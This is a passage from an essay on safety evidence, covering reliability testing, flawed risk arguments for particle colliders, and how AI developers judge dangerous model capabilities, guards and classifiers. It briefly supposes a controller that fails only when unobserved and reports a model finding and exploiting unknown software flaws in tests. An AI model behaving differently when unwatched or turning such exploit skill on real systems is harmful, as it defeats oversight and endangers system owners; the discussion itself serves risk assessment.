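Suppose none of the 2,995 tests included a cold start, a start-up after the reactor has cooled, but 1 real demand in 20 comes during one. Suppose also that a fault makes the system fail on a tenth of those demands. The system then fails on 1 demand in 200, five times as often as the rules allow. It would still pass all 2,995 tests, because none of them could trigger the fault. If the engineers had drawn their tests in the same proportions as real demands, about 150 would have been cold starts, and the system would have had about a 3 in 10 million chance of passing every test.

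Mayo's idea of a severe test explains the difference. On her account, a result is a good indication that an error is absent if the test did not detect the error but very probably would have if it had been there. Gardiner and Zaharatos (2022), in *The safe, the sensitive, and the severely tested*, compare an insevere test to a maths exam that gives students full marks for writing their names on the front. A high score on that exam is no evidence that a student is good at maths, and 2,995 passes without a cold start are likewise no evidence about cold starts.

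The severity of a test depends partly on the claim being tested. Gardiner and Zaharatos imagine a manufacturer that modifies the motors of 30 refrigerators and compares them with 30 others. The modified ones use less energy, by a statistically significant margin. But the change is worthwhile only if it saves at least 0.5 kilowatts, and the data test the claim that it does with a severity of only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same applies to the shutdown tests. A system that fails 1 time in 1,000 would fail at least one of 2,995 representative tests about 95% of the time, so passing them all is a severe test of the claim that the system is better than that. The same record is only weak evidence that the system is better than 1 failure in 10,000, because a system with that failure rate would fail at least one of the tests only about 26% of the time.

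Even a representative set of tests can leave one kind of demand poorly tested. With about 150 cold starts and no failures, the assessor can say at 95% confidence only that the system fails on no more than about 1 cold start in 50. That may be good enough while cold starts are rare. If the plant began shutting down every weekend, a much larger share of demands would come during cold starts, and the 2,995 passes would no longer support the overall limit.

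Nobody can test severely for every conceivable error, so Gardiner and Zaharatos combine severe testing with the relevant-alternatives theory. They use a condition philosophers call safety to decide which errors the evidence has to rule out. A belief is safe in this sense, which has nothing to do with accidents, if it could not easily have been false. They use sensitivity to explain what ruling out an error involves. Evidence is sensitive to an error if it would have been different had the error been present.

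The main example is a wrestler, Ronda, who comes home after a month abroad and wants to know whether she has gained five pounds or more. Her jeans still fit, but they might well fit even if she had gained the weight. Weighing herself is a much better test. If she worries that the scales are broken, she can try a second set, or weigh a dumbbell whose weight she knows. It is still possible that the scales weigh everything correctly except Ronda. No weighing could expose that, but the world would have to be very different for it to be true, so she can ignore it. She can stop testing when she could not easily be wrong given her evidence.

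This gives the assessor a better rule than Rescher's wording does for when to stop adding new kinds of test. A fault that appears only during cold starts could easily exist, and steady-state tests would give the same results whether it did or not, so she has to test cold starts. She doesn't have to test for a controller that fails only when it detects that no engineers are watching, because for this plant that possibility is as remote as scales that are wrong only about Ronda. The rule still depends on what "easily" means. Gardiner and Zaharatos acknowledge that theorists disagree about this, but reply that people can't do without the notion in ordinary thought.

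Something that could easily happen may still be improbable. Philosophers often say that a lottery ticket could easily win, even though a win is very unlikely, because so little would have to be different. By the same reasoning, a valve that fails at random on 1 demand in 1,000 could easily fail on the next one. The assessor should apply the rule to the claim that the system meets its limit, which can be true even if the valve sometimes fails.

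Sensitivity also separates good evidence from a high probability. In another of Gardiner and Zaharatos's cases, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and a court convicts one of the 100 only because he was there. He is 99% likely to be guilty, but the evidence would be exactly the same if he were the one who refused to join in. Suppose that 99 in every 100 controllers of one make meet the limit. That record bears on the risk to the neighbours and belongs in the assessor's prior, but it cannot help her find out whether the plant has bought the bad one. She has to test the controller itself to find that out.

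### Where testing runs out

At ten minutes a test, 2,995 tests take about three weeks of work around the clock. Stricter limits soon make this kind of testing impractical. Littlewood and Strigini thought the most often quoted requirement was the one for civil airliners, which is fewer than 1 catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. They point out that any one of an airliner's many critical systems could just meet this requirement and still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

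For equipment that runs continuously, the chance of surviving t hours at a failure rate of λ per hour is e^(−λt). At a rate of 1 failure per billion hours, this chance falls to 5% after about 3 billion hours. One unit would have to run for some 340,000 years without a failure to reach that total, and 1,000 units would need more than 340 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. They showed that someone who starts with no useful prior belief and sees a program run for some time without failing can give only even odds that it will run as long again without failing. Even odds of a billion more hours therefore require a billion hours of testing. Butler and Finelli considered a slightly different requirement in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center that also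 appeared in 1993. Their requirement was a 1 in 1 billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would take about 1.14 million years on average to fail once. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take about 114 years.

Some systems avoid this problem because engineers can test them much faster than they work in service. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see that first failure if each test lasted a tenth of a second. For a system that receives ten inputs a second, as a flight controller might, it was again 1.14 million years. For one that receives a single input a day, it was about 16 months. They warned that these figures are optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to test. Even so, an engineer can simulate more demands on a shutdown system in an afternoon than the plant would produce in a decade.

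One way engineers have tried to get round the problem is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. The program had been running for 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and for about 70 times after 130. Each gain took proportionally longer because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli applied a similar extrapolation to six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

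Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. But the versions, like backup controllers, tend to fail together on difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs. They failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

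Testing also cannot establish that highly reliable versions fail independently. Suppose each of two versions fails about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for a century and would probably see no joint failure.

A company's good record also provides too little evidence. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a development method that has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all n attempts so far. Someone who began with no opinion about the method should give the next attempt a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) of succeeding. After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product is not reliable enough. Combining the record with a long run of tests helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude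 needed to meet such requirements.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reporting that faster and cheaper computers had made much longer simulated testing possible. Other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that marks the results can be trusted. They also rejected the fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate that other writers had attributed to them. The limit depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it and what they know about similar systems. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million per demand. Twenty years later, the one for a proposed new British reactor needed 1 in 1 billion.

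### Driverless cars

Bishop and colleagues include self-driving vehicles among the systems that nobody can show to be safe enough by statistics alone before they enter service. The best-known calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock published for the RAND Corporation in 2016. American drivers were then killing about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

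Companies have since collected much of their mileage by carrying passengers. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, published a comparison based on 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They found a much lower rate of crashes with serious injuries than they estimated for human drivers in the same areas. The distance is about a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock asked for. At the human death rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, 56.7 million miles would produce 0.6 deaths on average, with a 54% chance of none. Even a record without deaths would therefore have been weak evidence that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

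Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a comparison of injury rates can reach a firm result much sooner. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries requires the assumption that the cars prevent both to a similar degree. That is plausible for many collisions, but a rare kind of mistake might cause few injuries and a large share of deaths. The miles already driven also have to resemble future ones. A company that moves its cars from dry city streets to icy motorways has not tested them in the conditions they will now face, and each time it changes the driving software, it has to explain why miles driven by the old version are still relevant.

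### When the best effort leaves the danger in place

These figures strengthen the objection to Rescher's description of sufficient evidence as evidence as good as anyone could reasonably ask for. Suppose a new controller must fail no more than once in a billion hours, and its makers run ten units for a year without a failure. Showing at 95% confidence that it meets this limit would take about 340,000 years of running one unit without a failure. Nobody could reasonably ask for that, so by Rescher's description the makers may already have enough evidence. Yet at the same confidence, their tests show only that the controller fails no more than about once in 29,000 hours, which is some 34,000 times the permitted rate.

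"All that can reasonably be asked" measures effort, and a controller can be dangerous however hard its makers tried. Using the phrase as a standard would also favour the wrong designs, because the more complicated a controller is, the less its makers can reasonably be asked to establish about it. They could then win approval on weaker evidence than the makers of a simple relay.

Aviation once came close to reasoning this way. Littlewood and Strigini quote a certification document for aircraft software that gave guidance on good practice but set no numerical requirement, on the grounds that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence. As Littlewood and Strigini understood it, the authorities still required a very low failure probability but, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted another method that was also insufficient. Some people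 later used Littlewood and Strigini's own argument, that such a low probability could not be demonstrated, to support the authorities' approach.

Experience with software counts against treating a fault too rare for the makers' tests to catch as a merely logical possibility. A defender of Rescher might treat it that way because the makers have found no sign of a fault, and so say that the controller meets the realistic standard. But a fault that shows itself once in 5,000 years causes an error about once in 44 million hours. Ten units would almost certainly run for a year without revealing it, yet it would give the controller an error rate more than 20 times its limit. Such faults made up about a third of those in some large systems, so the makers of another large program have reason to expect some, provided that facts about a class of systems count as specific to the case.

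Rescher has a better reply, because an assessor can hold to his stricter description, which requires the evidence to exclude any real possibility of error. If the makers have done everything possible and a real danger remains, she should say that nobody knows whether the controller is safe. She can consistently praise their work, accept that nobody could reasonably have asked for more evidence, and still judge that the evidence is not enough.

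Littlewood and Strigini drew much the same practical conclusion in 2011. They wrote that if engineers cannot show that a system meets its requirement, people can either put it into service with limited confidence or not use it at all. The authorities can also set a less strict requirement, at least for the system's early years, and openly defend it as a decision about acceptable risk. Butler and Finelli saw a similar choice between relaxing the requirement and giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and found neither option very appealing.

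Declining to call a system safe leaves open whether to use it. Littlewood and Strigini note that human surgeons make enough mistakes for even a moderately dependable surgical robot to reduce the danger to patients. A hospital could have good reason to use such a robot without calling it safe, if it tells patients what the tests have and have not established. The people in charge still have to compare harms and benefits, but they cannot present the result as something the tests have shown.

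Engineers can sometimes change the design so that less depends on a part that nobody can test well enough. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000. Designers who needed a lower figure had to add separate protection. A plant could, for example, fit a mechanical relief valve alongside its software, though the assessor would have to check for causes that could disable both. To show with 95% confidence that the software fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, engineers would need 29,956 tests without a failure, which would take about seven months at ten minutes each.

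## Allowing for mistakes in the safety argument itself

Suppose the software passes all 29,956 tests. The assessor still has to explain why this result, together with the drawings, inspection reports and records of past demands, shows that the system is safe. She may make a mistake, such as confusing two units of pressure or believing that the tests included cold starts when they did not. She can rely on the failure probability she calculates only if her argument is sound.

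### Adding the chance of a mistake

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this. Let X be a disaster and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A report on the danger gives P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. The probability that people need is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 1 billion. Its argument looks solid, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 1 in 1 million, a thousand times the report's figure. An estimate of zero needs the same correction, because the argument for it could also be flawed.

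When a report puts a risk at 1 in 1 billion, the true figure could be much higher but hardly any lower, so a flaw in the report is more likely to have made its figure too low than too high. For risks of middling size, Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw could just as well have made the figure too high.

The correction matters less for the shutdown system, which has a modest limit of 1 in 1,000. Suppose the safety case puts its failure probability at 1 in 10,000, and that a system with a seriously flawed safety case might fail on 1 demand in 50. The average failure probability would stay within the limit as long as the chance of a serious flaw was below about 4.5%. A careful review might justify confidence that it is. If the limit were 1 in 1 million and the claimed figure 1 in 10 million, the chance of a flaw would have to be below about 1 in 22,000.

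Recorded error rates give an assessor reason to take this doubt seriously, though one who follows Rescher might ignore it because anyone can make a mistake and the doubt therefore applies to every argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the leading journals give. Hospital staff, who know that a wrong dose can kill, get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. None of these figures comes from safety arguments, and many of the errors were harmless, but the figures still make it hard to believe that a long argument has only a 1 in 1 billion chance of being wrong.

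Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in calculation, in the model of a particular situation and in the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory of his day did not include radioactive decay, which heats the planet. A second person who repeats the sums may catch a calculation error, but would probably miss an error in the model or the theory.

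### The safety of particle colliders

Physicists have had to argue that particle colliders will not destroy the Earth, and some of their arguments contained mistakes. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start a collider that smashes heavy atomic nuclei together. Some people feared that it would produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert the whole planet into matter like itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon and other bodies throughout their history, often with more energy than any collider can give a particle, and that these bodies still exist.

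Three physicists used evidence of this kind to calculate that the chance of disaster was below 1 in 500 million a year. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error, more than a million times the calculated risk.

The physicists also misread their own result. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), an article on whether a court could stop such an experiment, reports that they thought it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, pointed out that their calculation was consistent with a high probability of destruction over that time. At a risk of 1 in 500 million a year, the chance would be about 63%. A committee appointed by the laboratory's director described a bound of 1 in 5,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's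 criticism, it revised the bound to 1 in 50,000 and stopped trying to say what risk was acceptable.

In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a deeper flaw in the argument. Even if natural collisions often destroyed planets, anyone able to ask about it would live on a planet that had survived so far, so the Earth's survival is not enough to show that such collisions are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below 1 in 1 trillion a year, which was even lower than the original estimate.

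CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, faced similar fears about black holes when it was building the Large Hadron Collider. The Brookhaven committee had said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that CERN's new collider might, if space has hidden extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN report argued that any such black hole would quickly evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but nobody had observed. A year later William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, wrote with a colleague that it was an open question whether real black holes emit this radiation.

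In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered a safety argument in three layers. First, several theories imply that tiny black holes decay rapidly. Second, stable black holes could be dangerous when made in a collider but harmless when made by cosmic rays only if they quickly lost their electric charge, and current physics suggests they could not. Third, even stable, uncharged black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed certain white dwarfs, very dense stars that astronomers can still see. In the university press release *UCSB Professor's Paper on Safety of Large Hadron Collider to be Published*, Foulsham (2008) reported that Giddings considered the idea of Earth-devouring black holes "pure fiction".

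Johnson shows how others stated the conclusion more strongly as they repeated it. Giddings and Mangano had found no risk "of any significance". CERN's safety group, which relied on their paper, wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the committee that reviewed the group's report called it "proof". The committee's statement did not mention that, for black holes able to grow quickly, the astronomical evidence depended on eight white dwarfs, or that the data for five of them came from a single paper.

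Johnson also presents the history as a series of abandoned arguments, which is a little unfair to the physicists. CERN's safety group did stop relying on evaporation, but Giddings and Mangano kept it as their first argument and added two more in case it failed.

### Which doubts about the collider were realistic

In March 2008 the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed told the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability that "the Large Hadron Collider might make dragons that might eat us up". Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, calls this a straw man. Quantum physics gives almost anything some probability, so the chance of a dragon is no more reason to stop a collider than to stop using a kettle. For Rescher's purposes, the dragon is like the meteorite, a possible error that nothing in the case suggests. The critics were worried about black holes,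 which the collider might make according to published theories.

The objection that scientists have been wrong before is also too general. Johnson concedes that it "proves too much", because anyone could use it to stop any experiment. A court can make the doubt more specific by asking, as he recommends, how new a theory is, how quickly researchers are revising it, how many assumptions an argument makes and whether its authors' careers depend on the answer.

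The doubt about Hawking radiation was realistic in this sense, because CERN's 2003 argument relied on a process that nobody had observed, and an expert on that process had published reasons for caution. A realistic possibility of error does not have to be likely. Unruh evidently thought this error improbable, since he told a reporter that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

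Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, raised two specific objections to the 2008 argument. He suggested that black holes might grow much faster than Giddings and Mangano supposed, and that smaller ones might pass through white dwarfs without getting trapped. According to Johnson, Giddings and Mangano answered the first objection within weeks but not the second. The first objection used a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, who themselves argued in 2009, with a colleague, that the collider was safe. The second was still a reason to examine the argument about white dwarfs, and an assessor would not have been justified in dismissing it merely because Plaga was an outsider.

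A realistic doubt about an argument does not by itself establish a realistic danger, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The formula separates the chance that the argument is flawed, P(not A), from the chance of disaster if it is, P(X | not A). Johnson suggests that the ceiling on the risk is mostly the chance that the safety assessment is wrong, something like 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. That is correct as a ceiling, but the risk would reach it only if every flawed assessment led to disaster.

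Ord and colleagues ask how low P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, would have to be. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from an experiment that could kill 6.5 billion, the second term has to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such arguments contained a serious error, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified so low a figure. A physicist might try to justify it by arguing that a flaw in the argument would not create the extra dimensions that black holes need, but she would have to make that case and let others check it.

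Under the formula, people may still drop a pencil, although nobody can prove that this is harmless. Ord and colleagues argue that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause disaster. This resembles Hansson's test, which is to look for an equally plausible opposite effect. By contrast, the collider's critics could describe a way for it to cause harm, and nobody had suggested that leaving it switched off was equally dangerous.

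### A bound that allows for a false claim

Bishop and colleagues apply similar reasoning to complex systems that their makers cannot test for long enough. Experience in civil aviation and elsewhere shows that accepted safety claims for such systems are occasionally false. Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of badly wrong safety assessments. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded backup generators at Fukushima, and three reactors melted down.

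Two disasters do not show how often safety claims fail, because one would also have to know how many similar claims have held up. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often claims have been wrong and by how much. Until they do, an assessor has to use her judgement in the calculation. Let c be her confidence in a claimed bound q on the failure probability, and let w be the worst failure probability she thinks possible if the claim is false. The average failure probability, weighted by her beliefs, is then at most

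cq + (1 − c)w

In their example a system is supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1 billion, the assessor is 99% confident of this, and w is 1 in 1,000. The overall bound is

0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. If the makers tightened their claim to 1 in 1 trillion, the overall bound would barely change. If they found a way to raise confidence from 99% to 99.9%, it would fall to about 1 in 1 million. They would therefore do better to look for mistakes in their argument than to calculate a smaller number with it.

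The overall bound depends on the worst case the assessor assumes. If she could not rule out a system that fails every time, she would have to set w at 1, and the bound would be about 1 in 100. A past system whose safety case turned out to be wrong may help her choose a lower value for w, if it resembles the new one.

### Learning from use

Accident-free operation lowers the bound, as it did for the assessor who was 80% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000 and assumed the worst about the other 20%. After 1,000 successes, the worst case is close to a system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000, which would have had about a 37% chance of getting so far. Bayes's theorem then gives an average failure probability of

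(0.8 × 0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.37) ÷ (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.37) ≈ 0.000095

which is just under the 1 in 10,000 that Bishop and colleagues give for this example. Finding the worst case afresh for other numbers of demands gives these results:

| Demands without an accident | Worst-case average probability of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | About 1 in 125 |
| 100 | About 1 in 1,200 |
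| 1,000 | About 1 in 10,600 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 54,000 |

The bound falls quickly at first, then more slowly as it approaches the claimed 1 in 100,000. The assessor therefore knows least about the early demands, and Bishop and colleagues note that industries sensibly introduce some new systems in small numbers.

Suppose a new airliner has an unsuspected fault that causes a crash on 1 flight in 1,000, and investigators need a week after the first crash to find the cause. If 1,000 aircraft each keep making three flights a day during that week, there will be about 21 more crashes on average. If only 10 aircraft are in service, the average is about 0.2. Grounding the fleet at once would prevent these crashes, but airlines kept flying the 737 MAX after its first crash.

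Operators can find mistakes in a safety case sooner if they record near misses as well as accidents. A feed valve that closes two seconds late may do no harm when the demand on it is mild, but the delay gives the assessor a specific reason to doubt the safety case. If the operator records only runaway reactions, the assessor may wait years for the same information.

As with tests, a record of safe use counts only against failures that would have shown up in it. In August 2008 the CERN physicist John Ellis told colleagues that within a few weeks of starting the collider they would know that the safety group had been right. But Johnson points out that the black holes people feared might grow unnoticed for a very long time. Giddings and Mangano themselves estimated at least 300,000 years for one case. Plaga had asked CERN to raise the collider's energy in small steps, but a slow start helps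 less against a danger that takes so long to appear, and nobody could learn from a first failure that destroyed the planet.

### Arguments that fail separately

When failures would be too harmful to learn from, operators need safety arguments that do not all depend on the same assumption. If their flaws are independent, two arguments are far less likely to both be wrong than either one is. But arguments can share a weakness. If the pipe to the sensor were blocked, a test record and a design analysis that both depended on its being clear would both mislead the assessor. Equipment can share a weakness too. The plant's two controllers share a power supply, and at Fukushima a single wave disabled the backup power of several reactors.

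Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that some try to reach the same figure with different models and theories. They also suggest splitting the assessors into two teams. One tries to estimate the risk objectively, the other tries to show that the danger is real, and they criticise each other's work over several rounds. Critics who get credit for finding flaws have less reason to overlook them than engineers who want the plant to open.

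Bishop and colleagues also favour fallback claims about how bad things could be if the main claim is false. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the shutdown system fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. She is also 90% confident that, if she is wrong about that, a separate relief valve would keep the chance of a runaway to 1 in 100. If she assumes the worst in every other case, her overall bound on the chance of a runaway is about 1 in 180, compared with 1 in 20 without the fallback. She would still need experience of the system in use, or better arguments, to get the bound below 1 in 1,000.

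### Whether the checking ever ends

The people who check an argument can be wrong too. In 2007 a magnet unit for the Large Hadron Collider exploded during a test. The director of the American laboratory that had built it said that the designers and the engineers who carried out four reviews had all missed a very simple balance of forces. A careful assessor might therefore want someone to check the reviewers, and then someone to check that person.

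Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can fully allow for its own possible flaws, since that would take a further argument. They apply the point to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that people should take safety reports at face value. In the example that began with 1 in 1 billion, the estimate becomes

0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0000001

or about 1 in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's figure. Someone could go on to doubt the 90%, but would again arrive at a single average. An assessor can thus put a number on her doubt without settling every question about it. What she cannot do is find a final review that proves its own soundness.

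Rescher's demand for specific grounds allows checking to continue past the first step. People have found enough mistakes in careful technical arguments to make a mistake in a new one a realistic possibility, if facts about a class of arguments count as specific to the case. Rescher's remark that scientists can follow every rule and still reach a false result supports this. The assessor therefore has good reason to ask for a review. Reviewers also have a record of missing mistakes, so she has good reason to ask for a second review from people who did not share the first team's assumptions.

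Suppose a member of the safety committee wonders whether the records of past reviews are wrong. If he can point to a reason, such as a company that reported only its successes, the assessor should investigate. If he has no such reason, his doubt applies equally to every record anyone has kept, and Rescher would not require her to check further.

She may stop investigating the doubt, but she should not treat its probability as zero. A chance of error that every safety case shares still adds to each system's failure probability, as the chance of unimagined faults does. In Bishop and colleagues' calculation, it stays in the term (1 − c)w. The acceptable size of that term depends on how much harm a failure would do, not on whether the doubt has specific grounds.

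Operating the plant provides a check that does not depend on the safety argument being right. If the assessor has misread a drawing and the valve cannot close fully, it will stay partly open the next time it has to close, even if she reported that it would work. The plant's staff still need an accurate log of what happened, but they can check the log against the pressure recorder.

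## Judging AI models when danger cannot be ruled out

Anthropic and OpenAI, two large American AI developers, already describe some of their safety decisions in terms of what they can and cannot rule out. Their models learn from huge quantities of data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote, and the same model may answer a schoolchild's question and write a company's software. Assessors of AI models have much less to examine than the plant's assessor, who could inspect a valve and a wiring diagram, so they depend more heavily on tests.

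### Why knowledge of AI safety is fallible

Kaas and Habli developed their account of safety claims with AI in mind. Their main example is a system that predicts when a patient in intensive care can manage without a breathing tube. Removing the tube too early or too late can harm the patient, so the hospital needs to know that the predictions are good enough. Kaas and Habli argue that the hospital cannot know this infallibly. The developers' goals for the system do not fully determine how it behaves. Even someone who can see every connection in its neural network may not understand why it recommended removing the tube. Hospitals may also use the system on patients unlike those it learned from, for example in Tokyo when it learned from patients in London.

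Nobody has infallible knowledge about a valve either, so these arguments matter mainly because each can give an assessor a specific reason for doubt. An assessor in Tokyo would have such a reason, much as the plant's assessor did when nobody had tested the system during start-up. Kaas and Habli add that copies of one AI system can affect so many people that even fallible knowledge of its safety is hard to establish.

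Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, compare AI with systems such as aircraft flight controls, which engineers assure in eight steps. The engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that those requirements deal with every hazard. They then specify how the system will work, verify that the finished system meets the specification and the safety requirements, and present the whole argument in an assurance case.

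Much of this is difficult for a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build into their products. Its developer does not know where people will use it, so those companies have to carry out the first five steps. Specification and verification are difficult for any system that learns, because nobody understands in detail how it works. Developers therefore rely on methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that such methods give "very low confidence".

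They recommend surrounding the part that nobody understands with simpler devices, called guards, that engineers can verify. The plant's shutdown system is a guard. It needs only a pressure reading, and would work the same way whether a person or an AI model controlled the reactor. It is harder to build a guard for a model that gives advice, because no instrument measures whether an answer about biology will help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI models that check the requests its main model receives and the answers it gives. They serve partly as guards, but they are learned systems too, so engineers cannot verify them as they would a pressure switch.

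### What developers mean by "cannot rule out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but "could not rule out the need" for them.

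Taken literally, this is true of every model, since no set of tests can meet the logical standard. If Anthropic had meant only that the danger was logically possible, readers would have learned nothing about Opus 4 from the statement. Kaas and Habli recommend judging safety communication by the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people cooperating in conversation try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. By those maxims, readers should expect a company that makes such an announcement to mean something more specific.

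Anthropic did give specific grounds. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks that stand in for work on weapons, and some outside testers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, did not come near the threshold, though its tests of Sonnet 4 could not have excluded every logically possible error either. So the company distinguished between the models by the evidence about each, as the realistic standard does. This reading extends Rescher's distinction, since he did not write about AI.

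In one experiment, Claude Opus 4 came close to the limit that Anthropic had set for acceptable risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude without its safeguards. According to *Primers • Claude 4*, an online summary of the results, the group without Claude scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. The second score is 2.53 times the first, and Anthropic's limit was 2.8. The ratio for Sonnet 4 was 1.70.

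Opus 4's measured ratio of 2.53 was below the limit, but if the true scores lay at opposite ends of their margins of error, the true ratio could be as low as about 1.3 or as high as about 6.3. The result was therefore a specific reason to think that the true ratio might exceed the limit. An assessor who looked only at the 2.53 might have missed this and concluded that Opus 4 had passed.

OpenAI used similar words about cybersecurity in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), announcing that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached the level its policy calls Critical. A model at that level can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI based the statement on test results from the previous few days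 and on expert assessments. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

This was again a realistic possibility, and further tests soon confirmed it. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company believed Astra did meet it. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, built from known software flaws. The company worried that the model might have seen those flaws during training, so it built another benchmark from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws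 in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding in less than four weeks. Showing that Astra lacked the ability would have taken much longer. A working attack is direct evidence that a model can attack at least one system, whereas a failed attempt may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions.

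### Who has to supply the evidence

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company must use stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. This rule could not work if it covered purely hypothetical risks, which the European court that heard Pfizer's case rejected as grounds for restricting a product. Every model would then need the strongest safeguards in the policy, yet Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need the level above ASL-3.

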